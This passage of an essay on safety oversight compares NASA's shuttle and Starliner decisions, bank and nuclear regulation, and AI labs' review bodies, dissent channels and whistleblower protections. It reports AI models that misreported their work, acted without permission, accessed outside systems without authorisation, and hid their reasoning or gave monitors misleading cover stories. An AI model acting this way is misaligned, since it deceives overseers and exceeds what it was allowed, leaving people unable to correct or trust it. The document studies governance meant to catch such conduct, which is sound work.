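A piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. The analysts who found the strike on film wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could have taken. According to the accident investigation board's report, as published by Spaceflight Now, NASA engineers and managers made three requests for images and missed at least eight other opportunities to discover the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures but didn't ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. She found nobody and had the requests dropped. The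 engineers had to show that the damage might be serious before they could get pictures, but they needed the pictures to do so.

The engineers did their analysis without images, and their conclusion was full of uncertainties. The manager who reported it to Ham's team gave a short oral summary that left out most of the uncertainties. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a message warning of grave hazards but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

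Managers had also assumed that they could do nothing about serious damage even if they found it. The board disagreed and described a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew. People who see no remedy have little reason to look for a problem, and this applies to AI labs too. If a lab decides in advance how it would retrain or confine a failing model, its managers will find it easier to accept a worrying test result.

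### Habit or pressure?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how such decisions come about in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* presents her account alongside other explanations. Vaughan argued that over several years, managers and engineers had repeatedly seen O-ring damage, found a technical reason to accept it and flown safely. Each success made the next case of damage look more ordinary, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. In her view, the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. On the evening before the launch, she argued, they mostly followed NASA's own rules, including the expectation that engineers support a warning with numbers.

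The testimony supports much of this. Boisjoly's chart of concerns also listed the reasons for continuing to fly, and he had accepted those reasons for flights in normal temperatures. The managers had also called off the launch earlier that day because of crosswinds, which is hard to explain if they were determined to launch whatever the risk. They had a written limit for crosswinds but none for the temperature of the joint. The Presidential Commission described how NASA and Thiokol first overlooked a faulty design, then left it unrepaired and eventually accepted the risk.

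Other accounts put more weight on production pressure, citing Mulloy's remark about April, the promised flight rate and Thiokol's dependence on NASA's business. The commission was also harsher on individual managers than Vaughan was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The book calls this the dominant interpretation.

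Habit and pressure are more compatible explanations than the dispute suggests. Years of habit explain why no written temperature limit existed by January 1986. But norms do not change in half an hour, so pressure better explains why Thiokol withdrew its objection that night. Pressure also helps explain Columbia. The board thought that managers had grown used to foam, but habit alone cannot easily explain why they broke with their own practice in October 2002 by refusing to record an anomaly. Vaughan thought people had absorbed production pressure so thoroughly that nobody had to apply it. If so, Mason could have been under pressure even if he was sincere in saying that the NASA managers' remarks hardly affected him.

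If habit is the main problem, giving reviewers more time will not help, because those who have accepted many small violations will accept the next one too. Suppose the limit for some dangerous behaviour is 1 per cent of tasks, and reviewers accept any new model that is no more than a fifth worse than the last one they approved. After six models they could be accepting almost 3 per cent, without ever agreeing to a large increase. To prevent this, the lab would compare every model with the original limit and make each exception expire after one use. It could also bring in some reviewers who had not approved the earlier exceptions.

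If pressure is the main problem, new reviewers will also give way when they face the same deadline. In that case, the safety authority needs control over the schedule. The charter could guarantee a minimum testing period that begins only when the reviewers have the finished model and all the evidence, and it could forbid management from announcing a release date before approval. These rules would not remove pressure from the member states.

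Both sets of rules would have drawbacks. New reviewers know less about the system, and a fixed testing period delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. But the two NASA accidents involved both habit and pressure, so a lab that guarded against only one would be taking an avoidable risk.

### Starliner

NASA changed its safety organisation after both accidents. Boeing's Starliner capsule tested NASA's habits again in 2024, on its first flight with a crew. The capsule lost manoeuvrability as it brought two astronauts to the space station. NASA sent it home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule, months later than planned.

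In February 2026 NASA accepted an investigation that blamed the problems of Boeing's Starliner test flight on hardware failures, gaps in qualification, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious class, as it had done with Challenger and Columbia. "The most troubling failure revealed by this investigation is not hardware," the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said at a press conference covered by Scientific American. He blamed decision-making and leadership. Wattles's *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* reports that the investigators also found critical weaknesses in how NASA oversaw the project. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) mentions communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct.

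These findings suggest that some of the old problems had returned. But terms as broad as "cultural breakdowns" could cover shared goals, filtered information or schedule pressure, so we cannot tell from them which one mattered most.

NASA's decision in 2024 to send the Starliner capsule home empty is evidence against capture. Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the astronauts back, but NASA refused to take the risk, whereas in 1986 its managers had pressed a doubtful contractor to support a launch. NASA could refuse more easily because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home instead. It was like Laffont and Tirole's buyer who can do without the product.

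### AI companies in 2025 and 2026

At an AI company, the executives who want a release usually also make the final decision on whether it is safe enough. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, since software can run thousands of tests overnight, but people may need months to think of the right test. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months.

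Releases were still frequent in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned another for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). At this pace, the same reviewers may have to start on one model before they have finished thinking about the last, though frequent releases do not prove that testing was too short. NASA's staff had a similar problem when they struggled to prepare several flights at once.

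In November 2026 the news site Axios reported a rift between managers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at several companies felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

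The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but they were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Executives who seem out of touch may not have heard the researchers' concerns, or may have heard them and disagreed. Better information would help only in the first case. The companies' leaders have expressed similar fears in public. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. The staff seem to have fewer doubts about what executives believe than about what they will do when caution becomes expensive.

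Both companies told Mills they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it had postponed the first phase of training a recent model to allow more time for security work.

The sources also described a problem that NASA never had: the most advanced internal models sometimes hid the reasoning they write out before they act, or produced a misleading "cover story". Researchers have monitored models partly by reading this reasoning, so a safety panel could receive misleading evidence even if management passed on everything it had. Approval on that basis would be an honest error, unless managers knew the transcripts were unreliable and presented them as reassurance anyway.

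Some people at the companies favour keeping the strongest models for internal use. This would reduce the danger from outside misuse, but management could then avoid a safety authority that reviews only releases by using a risky model for its own research and never asking to release it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This point supports Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a separate checkpoint before a lab's own staff may use a model.

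AI researchers have more bargaining power than the engineers at Thiokol did, because their employers find them hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside the leading companies. A joint lab's director might hesitate to override researchers who could take their skills to a competitor. Their bargaining power would help the safety authority only while they agreed with it, and would weaken it if they wanted to go faster.

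### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal safety testing. The model had been planned for October and was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in both respects and was not reliable enough to release.

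This is evidence that commercial managers don't always get their way. OpenAI gave up an attractive product within weeks of its planned launch, and nobody had to prove that the model would cause a disaster. The researchers had an earlier model to compare it with, so they could point to a measured decline, which Boisjoly had been unable to do.

The circumstances also made caution unusually easy. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already calling for an industry slowdown, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a deceptive model that week could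 have badly embarrassed management. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, to sell. The decision shows that safety staff can stop a release when management has its own reasons to listen. They would face a harder test if the company badly needed the model and few outsiders were watching.

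## Which reporting lines protect a safety body from management?

OpenAI's managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when they had their own reasons to listen to the safety staff. Reporting lines matter most when managers have no such reasons, because those lines determine who can reward a reviewer for agreeing or punish her for refusing.

The word "independent" is too vague for a lab's charter. A reviewer may have a salary that the director cannot touch and still rely on him for every test result. It is easier to check six separate powers:

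| Power | What management could do with it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing reviewers | Choose people who already agree | Who draws up the shortlist and who votes |
| Paying them | Limit how much they can test | Which budget the money comes from, and for how long |
| Appraising them | Mark down an objector as uncooperative | Who signs annual reviews and decides promotions |
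| Dismissing them | Remove an objector, or threaten to | The permitted grounds and the votes required |
| Supplying information | Leave out awkward results | Whether reviewers can open test records without asking |
| Hearing appeals | Overturn a refusal quietly | Who decides a dispute, and who learns of the decision |

### NASA's test for software checkers

NASA already uses a version of this list for software. In its independent verification and validation programme, a separate team checks that developers have built a product correctly and that it is the right product for the mission. NASA's *IV&V Overview* takes its definition of independence from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and divides it into three parts.

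Technical independence means the checkers use their own expertise to assess the work. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation, which chooses what to test, how and when to test it, and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means an organisation other than the developer controls their budget.

Managerial independence would make the most difference at an AI lab. The team training a model could not set the reviewers' deadline or tell them to test whether the model helps with biological weapons but ignore its attempts to escape the test environment.

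NASA funds its software-checking programme from a directorate that does not build spacecraft, although projects may also pay for services directly. These payments let a cautious project buy extra checks, but they could weaken the programme's independence if it came to depend on the income. The National Academies explained in a 1993 study why a project should not control the whole checking budget. Large software changes close to a deadline call for more checking, but the deadline and a tight budget can push managers to do less.

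### What the Columbia board recommended

The shuttle programme's safety staff had much less protection. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission asked for a safety office independent of the programmes, with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA opened an office at its headquarters in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office's head never received direct authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 1990 Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and called for central funding, which NASA still had not introduced by 2003.

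Programmes bought safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy. Suppose a project at an AI lab pays for 2,000 hours of reviewers' time at €200 an hour. If the reviewers find a worrying result and want another 500 hours to investigate, they have to ask the project's manager for €100,000 to examine a possible problem with his own model, and he can refuse without disputing their findings.

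Lines of authority also overlapped. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles that spanned the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. The board called the position "a single point of failure without any checks or balances". He would have been on both sides of any disagreement between the programme and its overseers.

The board recommended a technical authority outside the shuttle programme, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would set the technical standards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, decide what counted as an anomaly, and have the sole right to grant waivers. The last two powers matter most for capture. With them, the authority would have decided whether to grant the six O-ring waivers before Challenger, which the booster manager granted, and whether to record the foam loss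 of October 2002 as an anomaly, which the shuttle's managers refused to do. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

The board drew on organisations that already worked this way. The director of the US Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, so a manager cannot easily wait for a more agreeable successor. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, checks the Air Force's rockets and formally certifies that each is ready to launch. The board reported that 2.9 per cent of the rockets launched under this system failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial ones. However, the figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in design and cost as well as in who checked them.

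### What NASA built

NASA's first response was close to the recommendation. Its chief engineer gave "warrants" to individual experts, each responsible for a system such as the shuttle's orbiter or for an engineering discipline. NASA paid for their work from a central pool. The experts did not report to programme managers, had the same authority as those managers on questions of human safety, and could take disputes to headquarters.

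This arrangement ended after the first shuttle flight following the accident, when a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the engineering departments of the space centres. Programme managers still could not change the safety requirements, and the engineers still had a separate line to the administrator through their centre directors. Griffin's change gave the authority to people who knew the projects well but were also closer to the work they were meant to judge.

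Within about a decade, one part of NASA had again combined independent oversight with management. GAO's *Exploration Programs’ Integration Approach* examined the organisation developing a new rocket, a crew capsule and their launch systems. The two officials responsible for independent oversight of its engineering and safety also held management jobs there that required them to watch budgets and schedules. At a major review in 2016, they evaluated areas they managed, which GAO called "grading their own homework".

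NASA had a reasonable defence. The technical side reviewed the two officials' performance, so programme managers could not mark them down for an objection. NASA also argued that someone with no part in the programme would know too little to be useful and might slow the work. But a separate appraisal does not remove the conflict when the same person has to answer for a late launch. NASA's chief engineer and safety chief admitted to GAO that the conflict was inherent, though both had great confidence in the people concerned. The former chairman of the Columbia board wanted the institution itself to protect technical authority from cost and schedule pressure.

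NASA only partly accepted GAO's recommendation to separate the jobs, but it did separate them for engineering in February 2018 and for safety in March 2019, according to GAO's updates to *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017). NASA said it did so because technical problems would become more frequent as the programmes moved into testing. The Columbia board had warned about the same mixture of roles long before, which suggests that a lab's founders should not expect a separation to last unless someone outside keeps checking it.

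The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is meant to be that outsider. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* explains that Congress created the panel after the Apollo 1 fire, and that since the Columbia accident it has had to report every year to the administrator and Congress on whether NASA follows the accident board's recommendations. NASA's managers therefore cannot keep the panel's findings to themselves, although the panel can only advise. A joint lab's reviewers could similarly report to the member states, but this would expose the reviewers to more influence from those states.

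NASA (2026) changed its reporting lines again in May, when it made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well. The centre directors report to him, while the heads of NASA's missions now report directly to the administrator, so the engineers and the mission heads have separate lines that meet only at the administrator. NASA said the change would protect autonomy in engineering decisions. But it also gave the chief engineer's job to a senior manager with many other duties, in a reorganisation that NASA justified mainly by speed. It is too soon to tell whether the separate lines will matter more than the chief engineer's management duties and the emphasis on speed.

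### Boeing and the banks

At NASA, the overseers and the managers both worked for a public agency. In US aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees carry out many of the checks that a new aircraft needs. These employees act for the regulator, but the manufacturer pays them and its managers control their careers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, as a lesson in what can happen when a regulator lets a company check its own product.

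Regulators delegate such work to the manufacturer because its engineers know the aircraft best. A separate inspectorate might also have missed the fault, since it would have relied on Boeing for much of its data. But an inspector who suspected a problem would not have had to raise it with Boeing while on Boeing's payroll.

Bank supervision shows that overseers can work inside a company without being employed by it. A bank supervisor may have a desk in the bank and see its records every day, but the state pays her, directly or through a levy on banks. She can begin with a question or a warning letter, then issue an order, block a dividend or require the bank to raise more capital. As a last resort, her agency can withdraw the bank's licence. Supervisors use the milder powers far more often than they withdraw licences, but a bank has more reason to answer a letter when it knows that an order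 may follow.

Anthropic cited this model in 2026 when it promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but note that it omits the supervisor's independent pay, graduated powers and ability to stop anything. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own overseers directly. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive and could use that power on a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

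The supervisor's powers would start in a contract and become law later. Bank supervision in the United States developed similarly. Before the country had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house examine any member under suspicion because of rumours, and suspend or expel it if it failed the examination. A joint lab could move faster, because the member states could write the supervisor's powers into the lab's founding treaty.

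Credit Suisse shows the risk of relying on such powers. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers against it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, FINMA never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening.

FINMA may have held back because it lacked the will, or because its strongest power was too destructive to use, since closing a large bank can start the panic that a regulator wants to prevent. A brief account of the case cannot establish which explanation is right, but either is a reason to give a lab's safety authority several moderate powers. If the authority could only approve a model or close the lab, it would tolerate a great deal before closing it. The authority would more readily order another test, disconnect a model from the internet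 or pause a run for three days.

The lab would have one advantage over a bank regulator. No training run can start without the panel's approval, so any hesitation by the panel delays the run, whereas a bank stays open while its supervisor hesitates.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). A Safety and Security Committee sits outside this reporting line. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and can appoint or remove all of its directors.

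The powers of OpenAI's safety committee rest on a memorandum that the company signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so the company cannot avoid a halt by loosening them. But the committee has to step in. If its members learn of a problem late or cannot agree, the chief executive's decision stands.

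Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company, so the same people are supposed to pursue its success and restrain it. OpenAI has partly addressed this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the memorandum was stronger than earlier proposals, but that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

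Anthropic separates the power to choose directors from the power to make decisions about its models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. When the company went public in November 2026, the founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The trust can therefore secure a majority of the board against the founders' wishes if the trustees are independent of them, but the founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

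Even strong-minded trustees could stop a dangerous release only indirectly. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and the board would then have to overrule management. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a risky model, and Frazier had seen no explicit rule that sends the question to the board. A joint lab's council would be in a similar position if it could dismiss the director but nobody could refuse a training run.

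OpenAI's history shows that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto. But in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority, while the employees who could leave and the investors who could withhold money had real authority. A lab's director could have similar support if the best researchers would leave with him.

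### Expertise, information and will

NASA had a separate technical reporting line in 2024, when Starliner lost thrusters on its way to the space station. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the investigators' interviews with 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. Witnesses often said that the programme's managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof in 1986, before most of these reforms existed. NASA eventually overruled Boeing and brought the capsule home empty, so the technical side had some power, but the reporting lines had not made disagreement easy.

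The investigators named NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the Starliner programme as a root cause, because the agency never gathered enough data to judge the spacecraft properly. In its 2025 report, the safety panel blamed the type of contract. NASA was buying Starliner as a service while the capsule was still in development, which interfered with the agency's responsibility for the crew's safety, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it bought a partly trained model from a company and accepted terms that kept the training records secret. Even reviewers who were completely independent of the lab's director could then lack the information they needed to judge the model.

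A reporting line may also depend on an event that managers control. NASA did not declare a mishap after Starliner's thrusters failed, and the panel found that this left people unsure who had the authority to decide what to do next. It recommended rules to make such declarations unambiguous and prompt. NASA said its administrator welcomed the report, but he does not have to follow it. An AI lab's charter could list the events that put the safety authority in charge, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission. Management could not then keep control by calling the event a minor fault.

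A good reporting line also cannot replace missing staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety personnel had belonged to the groups that discussed the foam strike but were "largely silent", partly because they lacked the capability and resources to challenge the programme's analysis. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the safety panel's four principles for technical authority, which include adequate resources and freedom from cost and schedule pressure. The panel worried about both after budget cuts in 2025. SpaceQ reports that NASA's workforce was on track to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960. An AI lab's safety authority could be even harder to staff, because it would compete with AI companies and the lab's own research teams for a small number of experts.

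The hardest thing for a charter to ensure is that reviewers will be willing to use their powers. According to GAO, the safety panel thought in 2013 that NASA's technical authority was working largely because strong people held the posts, and the panel warned that weaker appointments would bring more risk. Long terms and secure pay make it easier for reviewers to act with courage, but timid reviewers may still not use their powers.

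Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop work as unproven until someone has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer, so a yearly drill may help. A reviewer could halt a real training run for an hour without warning the director. The drill would show whether the engineers obey and whether the run restarts cleanly, but not whether the reviewer would give the same order on the eve of a launch, so the lab should also record how many decisions changed after a reviewer's challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this figure more informative than the number of stops, since a lab that responds to concerns early will seldom need to be stopped.

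## Do formal dissent channels work?

Even a determined reviewer can't act on a problem she doesn't know about. The people who train and test a model usually see its faults first, but their managers may not pass on their warnings, as senior NASA officials discovered after the Challenger disaster. A dissent channel gives staff a formal way to report problems without going through those managers.

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes two kinds of dissent channel. Reporting channels make sure leaders know about an objection but put little obligation on them to respond. Resolution channels require the organisation to examine the dispute and try to settle it. She recommends a resolution channel for an AI project because agencies tend to use them for technical disputes, and the project's most important disputes would be about whether a model is safe.

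The US State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, is closer to the reporting kind. Diplomats send a message to the department's policy planning staff, who must reply, but nobody has to reconsider the policy. In July 2021, 23 diplomats used it to warn that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he read the message and replied. Kabul fell a month later. The channel delivered an accurate warning to the top of the department, but it is hard to tell how much the warning changed. In 2017, about 1,000 staff signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary publicly said they should support the policy or leave.

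NASA's formal dissent procedure is a resolution channel that lets an engineer who thinks a decision is seriously wrong take it to the next level of management, and then higher, as far as the administrator. She and the person she disagrees with first write down the facts they agree on and their respective positions, so a manager can't leave her doubts out of a short oral summary, as happened with the analysis of Columbia's wing. The procedure existed during the Starliner flight, but some staff still found it exhausting to argue against the capsule.

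### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a procedure called Differing Professional Opinions. The NRC set out the rules in a July 2023 directive (NRC 2023) and revised the programme in March 2026. The 2023 version deals with most of the problems a lab would face.

Employees and contractors could file, except for the commissioners and some policy-making appointees. The dispute had to concern a position the agency had already adopted. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, covered documents still in draft. The dissenter would normally talk to her managers first. If that failed, she wrote a statement describing the position she disputed, her own view, and what might happen if the agency ignored it. A programme manager had 10 working days to check whether the dispute qualified, and could then try to settle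 it informally.

If the dispute continued, the agency normally set up a three-person panel. The dissenter could propose members, and one usually came from her list. No member could have authority over her, and as far as possible the agency excluded anyone who had helped form the disputed position. The panel agreed a summary of the issues with her so that it would answer the question she had asked. It was not supposed to consider her qualifications or motives.

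The panel had a target of 75 working days for its report. The report was not binding, and the decision normally belonged to the director of the office that had issued the disputed document. This was the weakest part of the procedure. In an AI lab, it would mean that the head of research decided a complaint about the research division's own safety case. The director did have to give the dissenter a written decision, with enough reasoning for an independent reader to follow.

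A dissenting employee then had 15 working days to appeal, but contractors could not appeal. Appeals went to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reported directly to them. Whoever heard the appeal did not need to appoint a new panel, and their decision was final. Meanwhile, the dissenter had to carry out any work that followed from the decision, even if she disagreed with it.

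The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2023 targets were 135 working days for the first decision on a formal dissent and 77 for an appeal. With the time allowed for filing the appeal, the process could take 227 working days, or about ten and a half months, without missing a target. Filing a dissent did not automatically suspend the disputed decision. At the Palo Verde plant, one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test (Lochbaum, 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). The plant's licence let the reactor run for 10 days with only one generator, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62. Agency staff filed formal dissents. Under the 2023 targets, the first decision on a dissent filed on the first of those 62 days would have been due about four months after the permission ran out.

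### Few filings and much fear

NRC staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The low number could mean that staff settle most disputes informally, which the agency encourages, or that they are afraid to use the procedures.

Surveys suggest that fear is part of the explanation. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports on a survey of staff who had raised formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter thought they had lost promotions. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The group must have been small, since there are so few filings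 a year, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several complaints about performance reviews.

Wider surveys avoid the problem of small numbers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General commissioned one in late 2015, with a response rate of 70 per cent. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that 68 per cent of employees that year said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. A fifth had heard of someone who had met a negative reaction within the past year. The group's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 per cent of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the Differing Professional Opinions programme. It adds that the NRC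 has intervened at power plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation than at the NRC.

These figures are about ten years old, and they measure fear and treatment rather than whether the dissenters were right. Still, the problem persisted despite repeated attempts to fix it. A review panel had already told the NRC to add an appeal and reduce the fear of retaliation (NRC 2002). In 2018 Utility Dive described a leaked internal study in which employees said they had lost promotions after using the agency's dissent programmes. Congress then required the NRC to report on how it was addressing the study's findings, as the NRC acknowledged in its response.

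### Faster answers since 2026

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling a Differing Professional Opinion from 135 working days to between 11 and 21. The new target for non-concurrences, which had been taking 59 days, is 11 to 15 days. Nuclear News reports that a new screening tool ranks disputes by importance to safety, so that serious ones get more resources. The agency now checks first whether it has already dealt with the issue, and staff who handle a dispute work on nothing else until they finish.

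The change followed the 2024 ADVANCE Act and an executive order from President Trump. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many disputes had little effect on safety and that it made no sense to spend years on them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had similarly argued that the agency should hear dissent without letting it consume disproportionate resources. They have a point, since an answer that comes after the event is of little use. But the agency had tried the faster process on only two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 working days. A panel that has to learn an unfamiliar subject may need longer. The screening tool also gives a lot of power to whoever applies it, because a low score means fewer people examine the problem.

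The NRC was also losing independence from the White House. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that Trump had dismissed a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required White House review of all draft rules. An employee who objects to a rule that the president wants may therefore be appealing to officials who answer to him. Her written objection can still be useful to others. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the NRC for every formal dissent filed over its rule changes and for management's replies. Their letter, released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), covers 27 sets of new rules. They could request these documents because formal dissents and the replies to them are written down.

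### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in early October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

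A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted within their roles and the company's norms, and denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

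OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and still planned to bring in outside evaluators.

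The two sides disagree about what the employees shared and whether the rules forbade it at the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but according to the letter, the company was still developing them during an unprecedented investigation. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and, when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it within minutes. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed its specific reasons.

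The public facts don't settle who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information, and the three have reputations to defend. Koch and two co-authors, who help whistleblowers professionally, argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the episode shows the danger of letting companies supervise themselves. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The NRC's enforcement office pointed out in 2014 that people may stay silent because they believe a colleague suffered for speaking up, whether or not she did.

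The case doesn't test a formal dissent channel, because the three wrote to the oversight bodies only after losing their jobs. But it suggests a rule for a joint lab. Before dismissing anyone who works on safety, the director would have to give written reasons to that person and to the safety authority, which could then check those reasons in private.

### Where whistleblower laws stop

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of AI developers from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an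 anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem.

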